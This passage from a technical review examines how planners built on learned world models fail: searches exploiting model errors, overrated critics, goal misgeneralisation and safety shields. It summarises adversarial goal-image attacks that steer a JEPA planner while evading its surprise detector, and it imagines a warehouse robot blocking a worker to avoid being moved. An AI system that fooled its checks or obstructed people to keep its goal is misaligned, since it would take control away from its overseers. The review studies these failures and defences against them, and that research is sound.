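On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the known plan never had a lower predicted cost than CEM's best plan. In one task, the model predicted that CEM's plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open. When Jia and colleagues applied the cost function to pictures of what had really happened, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. Applied to the model's predictions of the same pictures, it scored 0.54, so the problem was the predictions, not the cost function. Plans made without the model, by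 averaging the 30 most similar recorded sequences, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among recorded sequences solved at most 87.

Making the search four times larger lowered the true cost only on tasks where the search had been missing solutions, and the effect was clear only for DINO-WM. The cause of failure can also change within the same task. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal on Push-T, half of DINO-WM's failures became failures of the model rather than the search. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision had a similar effect.

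Jia and colleagues class Wall as a task where search is the problem, because the known plan had a lower predicted cost than the plan the search chose in 19 of 25 failures. This can be reconciled with the round-trip study, since one failure can fit both descriptions. Suppose an early plan works at a predicted cost of 0.30, the final plan fails at 0.05, and the known plan has a predicted cost of 0.02. The search replaced a working plan with a failing one, and it also missed a better plan with an even lower predicted cost. More rounds would help only if the search then found good plans, and on Wall it mostly found more bad ones.

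The predicted cost does not show how much search is best. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) gives one case in which a planner solved a task after four updates, at a predicted cost of 19.7, but failed it after eight updates, at a lower predicted cost of 10.3. The paper lists several possible causes, including an inaccurate model and the cost function itself. A planner with exact predictions can still fail if distance in latent space is a poor measure of progress. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), replacing the learned predictor on TwoRoom with an exact one lowered the success rate of planning with the ordinary latent distance by 5 to 8 percentage points.

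### Searching among familiar plans

A model's predictions may be inaccurate for plans produced by a long search but still accurate for other plans. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CriticJEPA* on the three-level planner that guides a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The planner improves its plans by gradient descent for up to 90 steps. The average error, measured from what the robot then did, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps and was 23.4 after 90, even though the predicted error kept falling.

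Next, they saved the simulator's state at 300 moments and carried out eight plans from each of three sources. A model that picked at random would choose the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the eight plans | Model picks the best | True error of its pick |
|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recordings that start from a similar state | 27% | 30.1 |
| A network that proposes plans for the goal | 22% | 23.0 |

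The model ranks the results of its own search no better than chance. It ranks recorded movements most accurately, but those weren't aimed at the goal, so even the one it picks is poor. The proposals come from a network that learned from recordings which movements lead from one state to another. They are aimed at the goal and similar enough to the recordings for the model to rank them.

CriticJEPA builds a planner on this result. The network proposes plans at each level, five short gradient steps adjust them with a penalty for moving away from the proposal, and the planner uses the world model to pick one. The success rate in the maze rose from 68% to 89%, with 26 times less computation. In a separate test on one of the models, two gradient steps raised the success rate from 84% to 95%, but 20 steps raised it only to 91%.

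CEM normally starts with random numbers, which make a four-legged robot's eight joints twitch independently, and the model was not trained on such movements. In *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), CEM instead searches over short codes, called skills, which a trained network turns into realistic sequences of movements for the robot's current state. The training makes the skills in the recordings follow the same bell curve from which CEM draws its first plans.

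A short proof explains why the match matters. Let $e$ be the model's error for one skill in a given state, $B$ its largest possible value, $q$ the distribution of skills in the training data for that state, and $\pi_0$ the distribution from which the planner first draws. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[e] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0)} ,$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the distributions are. A divergence of 0.02 adds at most 10% of $B$ to the expected error. At a divergence of 2, the added term is as large as $B$ and the bound guarantees nothing.

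Across four simpler tasks and three world models, success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%. In a maze with the four-legged robot, success on goals two cells away rose from 0.4% to 38%. The gains vanished when Couso Coddou and colleagues removed the training term that matches the distributions. The skills generally made the model more accurate on the plans the planner tried first, though not on recorded data.

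The bound does not cover later rounds, when CEM moves its curves away from where they started. On Two-Rooms, with goals 80 steps away, planning succeeded 94% of the time when it took the best plan from a single round of sampling, but only 69% when it ran CEM's usual rounds over the same skills.

Both methods consider fewer and more ordinary plans, an approach discussed earlier as a partial answer to Turner. This didn't hurt performance in these tests, because the recordings already contained good ways to achieve the goals. On Cube, CriticJEPA's network solved every task with its first proposal, without using the world model to compare proposals. A task that requires a movement absent from the recordings would better test how much a narrow search limits the planner.

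### Replanning and updating the model

Replanning lets an agent recover from many bad plans. On Wall, the first plan under the released settings solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan raised this to 88%. Those settings also stop each search after ten rounds, just before CEM starts losing good plans. On Cube, replanning helped less, raising success from 64% to 70%. The round-trip check, which prevents some bad plans, raised it by a further 11 points.

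Replanning can also hide the problem. Most benchmarks report only whether the agent eventually reached the goal, so an agent that recovers from a bad first plan gets the same score as one that never made the mistake, even in tasks where a bad first attempt can break something.

An agent can also learn from the failed attempt. Wang and colleagues tested a planner that updates its world model after each observation, and found that one small adjustment takes only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds. In mazes with layouts the model had never seen, adjusting the predictor layer closest to the inputs raised CEM's success rate from 49% to 71%. With block shapes that were new to the model, updating it nearly doubled the success rate. Updates helped less when the block or the target marker was recoloured red, probably because the model relied on colour to tell the two apart.

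These updates suit the problem because acting on a plan that exploits a model error produces an observation that reveals it. But the agent has to act on the bad plan first, and at the end of each episode AdaJEPA discards what it learned. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, instead correct the model before the agent uses it, by fine-tuning it on extra trajectories, including some altered to expose its errors. Planning by gradient descent then matched or beat CEM on various tasks in a tenth of the time. This training can cover only the errors that its own procedure finds, and a different planner may find others.

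### Trials on real robot arms

The best-documented test on physical robots is in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta. The model's encoder learned from internet video, and a predictor then learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, without rewards or success labels. The researchers ran the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations and doesn't search. Each figure averages ten trials in each laboratory.

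| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

A search against a learned model can therefore work on real objects in an unfamiliar room, but this search was tightly limited. In the timed comparison, the planner looked one action ahead and sampled 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. It could move the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres at a time, because larger movements were unlike the training data. A plan of one small action gives the search little chance to combine ordinary movements into a sequence the model mispredicts, as the search did on Cube.

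Frequent replanning also compensates for errors of scale. In one test, the gripper needed to move about 10 centimetres, but the movement with the lowest cost under the model was about 5. The arm still reached its target because the planner used a new observation to choose each next movement.

The planner took 16 seconds to choose each action. It was sensitive to the camera's position because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm's axes point, and the arm's base is often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one. They also warn that errors build up in longer predictions and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with plan length.

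The trials don't show how many failures came from the search exploiting the model, because nobody carried out the plans from earlier rounds. The paper attributes the missed grasps to imprecise movements, such as closing the gripper just beside the rim of the cup.

### Goal pictures and distant goals

For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave V-JEPA 2-AC three goal pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The planner worked towards each in turn for a fixed number of steps. It found the movements, but a person had decided that it should grasp the object first. In the later trials, Zholus and colleagues made each goal picture by moving the arm through a set motion and putting the object into position by hand.

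Plans in the round-trip study are 25 actions long, and those on Push-T in the study by Jia and colleagues cover 30 simulator steps. The tasks contain no people, no off switch and nothing worth acquiring for later. Byrnes's argument about instrumental convergence concerns agents that gain by keeping control of their circumstances. An agent that tends to keep such control would get the same score on Wall as one that doesn't, so the absence of this behaviour in these experiments is no evidence either way.

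A goal picture doesn't remove the possible incentive. If the trolley keeps planning towards a picture of itself at the dock, it will drive back whenever a worker moves it. With plans a few seconds long, that is all it can do. If it could plan an hour ahead and predict what the worker would do, blocking the aisle beforehand might give a lower cost. The picture also doesn't specify what should happen on the way. In the trials by Zholus and colleagues, a robot that drops an object several times before placing it still counts as successful, and a planner that scores only the final picture doesn't penalize the drops.

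Experiments with today's planners can't settle the question because the planners fail at distant goals of any kind. Even with skills, the four-legged robot reached a goal four cells away only 6% of the time. Better predictions and narrower searches should extend that range for good and bad goals alike.

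## Tests of learned costs and critics

The cost function may cause part of the difficulty with distant goals. A planner that works towards a goal image needs the distance in latent space to shrink as the real situation gets closer to the goal.

### Latent distance and physical distance

In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on five simulated tasks. For pairs of pictures, they calculated the distance between the latent states and the distance between the physical states, such as the position and angle of the block in Push-T. They computed the rank correlation between the two distances, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For LeWM on Push-T, it was only 0.13.

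The table gives the correlations and the average planning success across five search budgets. The last column is for SCALE, the paper's modified version of LeWM.

| Task | Correlation, LeWM | Correlation, DINO-WM | Success, LeWM | Success, DINO-WM | Success, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 64% | 52% | 68% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 79% | 73% | 81% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64% | 63% | 71% |
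| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.85 | 83% | 98% | 93% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 81% | 90% | 83% |

LeWM's latent states do contain the physical information, because a separate network can learn to read most of it from them accurately. But such a network can amplify a weak signal, and a plain distance can't. Suppose the warehouse trolley's latent state has ten independent numbers. Two of them give its position and have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other eight describe the boxes in view and the angle of the camera, and have a standard deviation of 1. For $n$ position numbers with standard deviation $\alpha$ and $m$ others with standard deviation 1, all following bell curves, the ordinary correlation between the squared latent distance and the squared distance in position is

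$$\rho = \Big(1 + \frac{m}{\alpha^4\, n}\Big)^{-1/2},$$

which comes to 0.12 here. A network could recover the position exactly, but the planner may still prefer a plan that ends with the right boxes in view to one that ends at the dock.

SCALE adds a term to LeWM's training that favours a high correlation between the two distances. This improved average success on all five tasks. As a control, Hu and colleagues used the same physical data to make the physical state easier to read from LeWM's latent states. The correlation stayed about as low as before, and planning improved less than with SCALE on every task except Push-T.

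A high correlation isn't enough for good planning, though. On Push-T, DINO-WM has a much higher correlation than LeWM but solves fewer problems, probably because its relative prediction error is about eight times as large.

A wide search also needs an extremely reliable distance. Hu and colleagues proved that if the predictions are perfect and the planner picks the best-looking of $M$ plans, the squared physical distance from its result to the goal exceeds that of the best plan by at most

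$$2\,s\,\sqrt{M(1-\rho)},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of that squared distance among the plans and $\rho$ is its correlation with the squared latent distance. To keep the loss below one standard deviation, the guarantee requires a correlation of 0.975 for ten plans and more than 0.999 for 300. This is a worst case, but it gets worse with more plans for the same reason as the optimiser's curse.

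Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (November 2026) reproduced the figure of 0.13 in *Spoofing the Latent State* and gave a different explanation. They redrew 4,000 Push-T scenes with the block moved slightly. The latent distance rose steeply at first, reaching 88% of the distance between two unrelated scenes by the time the block had moved 32 pixels, a seventh of the picture's width. It could hardly rise further after that, so it ranked most random pairs in almost random order. Among the closest 5% of pairs, the correlation was 0.41. Moving the block by one pixel also changed the latent state about three times as much as moving the agent by one pixel.

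On Push-T, LeWM's cost function can therefore guide the last part of a push but provides little guidance from further away, so the correlation of 0.13 does not show that the planner ignores the block. Bhosikar and colleagues did not repeat this analysis on Cube, where the correlation was 0.00.

SCALE also leaves people to decide what the distance should measure. *SWIM* (2026) points out that SCALE gives equal weight to every physical quantity on the list people supply, so an irrelevant quantity can distort the distance. If engineers listed the trolley's position and the brightness of its lamp, the planner would try to match both. Hu and colleagues chose their lists by hand and left out velocities. Engineers can make mistakes when choosing the list, as they can with any other way of writing a cost function.

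### A distance that counts the steps left

Physical distance can also be a poor measure of progress. A trolley one metre from its dock may be on the wrong side of a wall, with 40 metres still to drive. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (January 2026), Destrade, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to make latent distance approximate the remaining cost, which in effect makes the encoder a critic. Each step before the agent reaches the goal has a cost of 1, so the distance is roughly the number of steps left, with later steps discounted.

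The agent in the recordings moved at random, which usually takes far longer than necessary to reach a place. The training rule compensates by giving more weight to moves that turned out better than the current estimate. Suppose the trolley took 5 steps to reach the dock from a certain spot one time and 20 another. The average is 12.5, but if the better result counts nine times as much, the estimate settles at 6.5.

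That is sensible if the trolley took a good route the first time and a bad one the second. If it took the same wet ramp both times and slipped once, 6.5 is too optimistic. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased in environments with chance events.

The tests used mazes with new layouts and a task in which an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The door task had two sets of recordings, one with small movements and one with large. The method in the third row of the table uses a distance that can differ between going from A to B and going from B to A, which makes sense for a steep ramp that is harder to climb than to descend.

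| Latent space | Wall, small movements | Wall, large movements | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Distance approximates steps left | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| The same, with one-way distances | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The best version beat ordinary training in all three settings, although in the maze it succeeded only about seven more times in 80 trials. Training the encoder on both objectives at once worked less well than training it only on the number of steps left and adding the predictor afterwards.

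The learned distances are probably least accurate for faraway goals, because the training data include few pairs of states that are far apart and discounting flattens the cost at long distances. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving ten steps closer lowers the cost by 8.6 if the trolley starts 20 steps from the dock, but by only 0.5 if it starts 310 steps away. A small encoder error can hide a difference of 0.5. Destrade and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of latent spaces in which higher levels handle longer distances.

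### How a planner and its critic drift apart

The best measurements of a critic inside a planner come from TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead with a learned world model and adds the critic's estimate of everything after that. (It uses rewards, so its critic overrates a state by giving it too high a number.) It also has a policy network, which suggests actions to the planner and takes part in training the critic. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the critic's estimate for that step moves towards

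$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big),$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate for an action in a state and $\pi(s')$ is the action that the policy network would choose next. The trouble is that the planner chooses the agent's actions, and it may choose differently.

Suppose the trolley comes to a junction. Turning right is worth 20. Turning left leads to a dead end and is worth 5, but the critic rates it at 50, so the policy network favours the left turn. The planner looks three steps ahead, predicts the dead end and turns right every time. The trolley's memory therefore contains no left turns, so training never corrects the critic's estimate of 50. The critic's estimate for the aisle before the junction is calculated as if the trolley will turn left, so it also rises to about 50. When the trolley is further away, the planner chooses this aisle over another route that is worth 30. The trolley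 then turns right at the junction and collects 20.

In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this problem **policy mismatch** and illustrate it with a similar toy example. To measure its effect, they compared the critic's estimates with the rewards the policy network collected over 100 episodes.

| Task | Numbers in each action | Critic's overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
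| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, crossing slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

On the running task, the critic's estimate was almost 23 times the true value. The ratio is probably this large partly because the policy network earns little on hard tasks, so the true value is small. A large overestimate isn't always harmful, since a planner only needs to rank its plans correctly. In tests by Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model*, TD-MPC2 eventually scored 884 out of a possible 1,000 with the trotting dog, but 66 with the running humanoid.

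Looking ahead three steps doesn't dilute the critic's errors much. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the planner still multiplies the critic's estimate by 0.97.

In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that the critic causes the low scores. They trained a second policy network to imitate the planner, which made the network much better than TD-MPC2's own. Performance did not improve when this network only suggested actions to the planner, but it rose when the network replaced the original one in the critic's training.

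Lin and colleagues solved much of the problem with fewer than ten lines of code, which keep the policy network close to the actions the planner has taken. The overestimates shrank on all four tasks, and the average score on a set of humanoid tasks more than doubled. Zhan and colleagues also pull the network towards the planner's actions, but give more weight to those the critic rates highly. Their method raised the average score on seven humanoid tasks from 339 to 821.

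*Dream-MPC* (2026) repeated the measurement on a running dog and found a smaller overestimate, which became an underestimate by the end of training. It also tested whether disagreement among five critics could serve as a warning. Episodes with more disagreement had much lower rewards, with a rank correlation of −0.88 when the agent planned by sampling, and the critics' errors also tended to be larger in those episodes. This makes disagreement a more promising warning than the novelty scores that failed on Wall.

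In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) lower the critic's estimate for the end of a plan when several critics disagree. Together with two other changes to training, this raised the score from 98 to 387 for a simulated humanoid balancing on an unstable board and from 199 to 466 for one jumping hurdles. But the score for running fell from 852 to 658, and all three new scores varied widely between training runs.

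*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar penalty at a different point. Some planners make new plans from old states in memory to give the policy network fresh examples to imitate. The agent never carries out these plans, so it may never discover an error they exploit. *EfficientTDMPC* therefore penalises plans whose estimated values are uncertain. The penalty is optional because caution helps on some tasks and slows learning on others.

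LeCun's simplest critic learns from recorded costs. This would prevent the mismatch between two policies, but the critic would still have no records from places the planner avoids.

The humanoids with the worst critics mostly performed poorly rather than skillfully pursuing an unintended goal. Lin and colleagues describe their movements as exaggerated.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and co-authors, describes the classic experiments on **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere,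 the agent often ran past it to the end, still dodging monsters and pits.

The reward function was correct, but nothing in the training levels required the agent to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. In another game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when they were plentiful later, the agents kept collecting more than they needed.

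Langosco and co-authors also tested the actor and the critic separately and found that they had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave high values to positions near the wall at the end of the level, whereas the actor seemed to have learned something closer to "move right". So an agent may not have learned a single goal, even in a simple game.

These agents did not plan with a world model. The actor chose every move and the critic was used only in training, so the famous behaviour is evidence about actors. In LeCun's Mode-2, the cost and the critic guide the search, so the smaller finding about the critic is more relevant there. A planner with the same critic would look for an efficient route to the wall whenever the coin was beyond its planning horizon. If the coin came within the horizon, a correct reward or intrinsic cost could still lead the planner to it.

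Nobody seems to have run the coin experiment on TD-MPC2 or a JEPA planner. The studies of TD-MPC2 described above test critics only on the tasks they were trained for, where a critic that values the wall would score the same as one that values the coin. To tell them apart, researchers could train the planner with the coin always at the end, then move the coin and check whether the planner approaches the coin or the wall at several planning horizons.

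### Altered goal pictures

Bhosikar and colleagues provide direct evidence that a JEPA planner can competently pursue a wrong goal, although in this case an attacker chose the goal. They altered each pixel in Push-T goal images by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels, too little for people to see, so that LeWM's encoder would encode the block in a different place. They left the world model, the search and the live camera images unchanged.

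Over 300 trials, the success rate fell from 87% to 32%. With changes of up to 8 levels it fell to 21%, close to the 18% seen when the planner was openly given a picture of the wrong goal. Random noise of up to 8 levels had no effect. With the larger changes, the block ended up nearer to the attacker's chosen position than to the true goal in 65% of trials. So the planner was often pushing the block towards the position the encoder had registered, and most of the failures weren't random.

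Altering the live camera images instead of the goal picture lowered success to 35%. Altered goal pictures also worked on LeWM's three other standard tasks.

| Task | Original goal picture | Altered by up to 8 levels | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87% | 21% | 88% |
| TwoRoom | 86% | 30% | 87% |
| Reacher | 61% | 26% | 60% |
| Cube | 70% | 53% | 71% |

The Cube results overstate robustness. The encoder was fooled as thoroughly on Cube as elsewhere, but in 73% of trials the cube started close enough to the goal, so the planner often succeeded by leaving it roughly where it was.

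LeWM has a built-in warning signal, the surprise score, which measures how far each new observation is from the world model's prediction. It detected every case in which a single camera image had been altered, but only 44% to 59% of cases in which the attacker altered all the camera images consistently, at a setting with a 5% false-alarm rate. It can't detect an altered goal picture, because the world model never predicts the goal picture. A more accurate world model would not fix this.

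The attack requires access to the encoder's internal parameters and to the digital images before they reach the encoder. Bhosikar and colleagues did not test it with physical objects in front of a camera. They also did not test new defences, though they suggest checking whether the goal picture is consistent with the first camera image. The planner's own search can't alter the images this way because it chooses movements, not pixels. Random noise was harmless, which suggests that ordinary camera faults rarely have the same effect, so the study is mainly a warning about security. It also shows how vulnerable a working planner is to pursuing a wrong goal when its whole objective depends on one encoder.

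### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, is a useful test of a critic because it doesn't need a learned world model. The rules of Go determine exactly what position follows each move. KataGo searches through possible continuations, using one learned output to suggest moves and another to estimate who will win. If it misjudges a position despite a long search, the error comes from those learned outputs or from a search they misdirected.

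In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings strong enough for superhuman play, but played poorly enough to lose to human amateurs. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a large ring around some of the attacker's stones while the attacker slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

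More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. KataGo has an exact model of the game, but this doesn't help with positions its search never examines, and the capture of the ring is many moves away when it makes its decisive mistakes. Until the search reaches that capture, it relies on estimates that rate the ring as safe, and the learned move suggestions direct it away from the moves that would reveal the danger.

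KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and these rings rarely came up in those games, so an opponent had to create them. A warehouse trolley has no such opponent, but Byrnes predicts that a capable agent's own search will find its critic's errors, and searches already find adversarial plans without an outside attacker. KataGo's losses show that a critic can be excellent in the situations it usually evaluates and still have a large, consistent error in similar ones, but they don't show how often a planner would run into such an error by itself.

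KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others. One repeatedly trained KataGo against new attackers, and the other replaced its network with a different type, a vision transformer. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat the three versions in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Retraining a critic on its recorded mistakes, as LeCun's agent would do, can therefore correct those mistakes but leave similar ones, even in a game where the program can lose as many times as it needs to learn.

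## Tests of safety constraints inside the planner

A guardrail can limit the harm from a critic's errors by rejecting plans that the critic rates too highly. LeCun's claim that his agents would be controllable rests largely on such guardrails, and researchers have tested several kinds on agents with learned world models. Most of these tests require a simulated robot to avoid obstacles or stay within a physical limit.

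### How a planner can enforce a limit

The simplest guardrail is a weighted penalty, as in LeCun's 2022 formula. Choosing the weight by hand is hard, since a weight that protects a worker on an ordinary day may be too low when the warehouse trolley's battery is nearly empty. Many methods therefore adjust the weight automatically. If $J(\pi)$ is the task cost of a policy, $J_s(\pi)$ its total safety cost and $b$ the limit, they solve

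$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_s(\pi) - b\big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the agent exceeds the limit, for example when the trolley may bump into two shelves a day and hits ten. Because the weight rises only after the bumps, this method suits damage that people can tolerate while the agent learns.

A hard constraint needs no weight, because the planner rejects every plan over the limit. If no plan passes, the planner must still act, and it usually carries out the plan with the lowest predicted safety cost.

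A safety filter sits between the planner and the motors. If an action would lead to a state from which the agent can no longer avoid harm, the filter replaces it with a safe one, such as braking. It lets all other actions through. If the trolley needs 1.5 metres to stop, braking 1 metre from the edge of a loading ramp is too late, so the filter has to brake at least 1.5 metres away.

All these mechanisms depend on predictions, which may be slightly wrong, so engineers can add a safety margin. **Conformal prediction** sets the margin from measured errors. Suppose engineers record how far the trolley stopped from its predicted position on 1,000 trips, and the 951st smallest error is 12 centimetres. If the next trip is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it is 12 centimetres or less is 951 in 1,001, or 95%. With a 12-centimetre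 margin, the planner rejects a plan predicted to stop the trolley 10 centimetres from a worker and accepts one predicted to stop it 20 centimetres away.

For $N$ measured errors and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the margin is the error with rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The errors can follow any distribution, but this assumes that the next trip is like the recorded ones.

### Violations while the agent is learning

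*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds safety costs to Dreamer 3 and cites LeCun's cost module as a precedent. The world model learns to predict each state's reward and safety cost, and a second critic predicts safety costs further ahead. One version trains a policy with an adjustable penalty. Another searches with a constrained form of CEM, which samples 500 plans of 15 steps in each of six rounds and picks the most rewarding of those within the safety limit.

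On five navigation tasks with camera images, the penalty version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe method with a world model, and its safety costs were 94.3% lower. In a car-racing game where each step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the safety cost, Dreamer 3 skidded on about 580 steps per episode. SafeDreamer skidded on 0.04 steps per episode, and its reward was less than 2% lower. On a racetrack lined with barriers, SafeDreamer reduced safety costs from 56 to 0.4 per episode but earned a fifth less reward.

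These figures describe the agents after training. Huang and colleagues also track safety costs throughout training and say that their agents behave safely from the beginning. But the first training data come from a random policy. The cost model learns what a hazard is from the safety costs in its data, so the data must include collisions with obstacles before the agent can learn to avoid them.

An agent can avoid real violations during training by practising only inside a learned simulator. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), agents trained this way for a racing task spent no real time on the grass, whereas a standard method that practised in the real environment spent roughly 50,000 steps there before reaching its best score. This result follows from the training design and doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will stay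 on the track. The VizDoom agent showed how badly a policy can do outside the model it was trained in.

A low violation count can also mean that the agent does very little. A robot in the navigation tasks starts in a safe place and would break no rules if it stayed there. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compared several methods using sensor readings instead of images. SafeDreamer had very few violations but gave up a lot of reward, and it failed to learn at all on two tasks with walking robots.

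The learned cost model also makes a limit of zero impractical. Its output for a safe state may be a positive number such as 0.001, which adds up to 1 over 1,000 steps. With a limit of zero, the planner would reject every plan, so Huang and colleagues set the limit to 2 for the camera tasks. The planner can therefore accept a plan with a small predicted chance of a collision.

Planners can violate safety constraints even without prediction errors. One method in the comparison searched with the simulator instead of a learned model, but had no critic to forecast safety costs after the last step of the plan. It struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, because a plan can satisfy every constraint for 15 steps and leave the robot boxed in at the end.

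### Plans that the model had flagged

Sampling planners use a constraint only to sort plans they have already drawn. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) uses the constraint to direct the search. The method starts from a sampled plan, replaces the planning problem with a simpler one that is accurate near that plan, solves the simpler problem exactly, and repeats this up to 40 times.

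The world model is a JEPA trained on recordings that include both safe movement and violations. A separate network, the barrier, estimates the distance from each predicted state to the nearest hazard. The planner subtracts a safety margin from this distance and allows the remainder to shrink by at most 5% per step. If a trolley is 1 metre from a worker and the margin is 0.2 metres, the remainder is 0.8 metres. The remainder must be at least 0.76 metres after the next step, so the trolley must then be at least 0.96 metres from the worker.

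In the tests, a simulated robot drove to a series of goals among hazards, and each episode ended at the first constraint violation. The new planner violated a constraint in 21% of episodes, compared with 25% for CEM and for MPPI, which drew 128 times as many samples. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it disappeared when Younger pooled the results from all six world models that planned ten steps ahead. Without a sampled plan to start from, the new planner failed in 58% of episodes.

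Between a fifth and a quarter of episodes ended in a violation even though every planner had an explicit safety constraint. Depending on the planner, 93% to 98% of violations came within ten steps of a plan that had failed the barrier test inside the model, so undetected hazards were not the main cause. In these cases the planner had found no plan that passed, and it carried out one that failed because the design specified no alternative.

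The results suggest that the model can recognise danger. After a plan passed the barrier test, a violation followed within ten steps only about once in 2,000 steps. In the Wall task, by contrast, no warning score worked well on the plans the search had chosen. The barrier probably did better because it learned from measured distances to the hazards.

When no plan passes, the robot could stop, or the warning could trigger a fallback controller, as Younger suggests. But a violation followed a flagged plan only about once in 30 steps, so a robot that stopped at every warning would usually stop unnecessarily.

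A larger safety margin is also only a partial remedy. On the task with eight hazards, raising the margin from zero to half a metre cut the share of episodes with a violation from 57% to 7%, but the robot got much less done. On the more crowded task, the share fell from 37% to 13% with margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at half a metre. At that margin, there was often no permissible plan near the current one, so the planner again carried out plans that failed the test.

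### A tested way to stop

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) combines a margin with the fallback that Younger's planner lacked. It uses an unchanged LeWM, the same kind of world model used in earlier block-pushing experiments. One added network converts LeWM's predicted latent states into the vehicle's future positions and angles, and another marks unsafe areas in the current camera image. The planner can then check for collisions in physical space instead of judging safety from latent states.

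The method calculates the margin from 1,000 recorded trips and an accepted failure rate of 5%, as in the trolley example, but here the prediction covers a whole path. For each trip, it divides every error in position or angle by the largest error of that kind at the same step in the training data, and takes the highest ratio. Because the margin is based on these highest ratios, it covers the whole path.

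The shield checks whether the vehicle could carry out the first part of a plan and then brake to a halt without leaving the safe area, even with the worst error inside the margin. It then checks the first two parts followed by braking, and so on until a check fails. The planner keeps the longest version that passed. The vehicle therefore always has a way to stop that has already passed the check, provided it had one at the start.

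Kim and colleagues tested this on 96 parking manoeuvres in each of three simulated settings. A collision, leaving the permitted area or folding the trailer against the tractor counted as unsafe. The table shows the share of manoeuvres that ended in the right place without an unsafe event.

| Planner | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, photorealistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large penalty for predicted collisions | 29% | 35% | 57% |
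| Position predictions, no shield | 75% | 60% | 84% |
| Shield without a margin | 78% | 73% | 98% |
| Shield with a margin | 84% | 82% | 99% |

With the penalty, the vehicle did something unsafe in 37%, 42% and 13% of manoeuvres. With the full shield, it did nothing unsafe in 288 trials, even when a manoeuvre failed. The margin matters most for the trailer, because a small error in its angle moves its tail a long way. For a 10-metre trailer, an error of 3 degrees moves the tail by half a metre.

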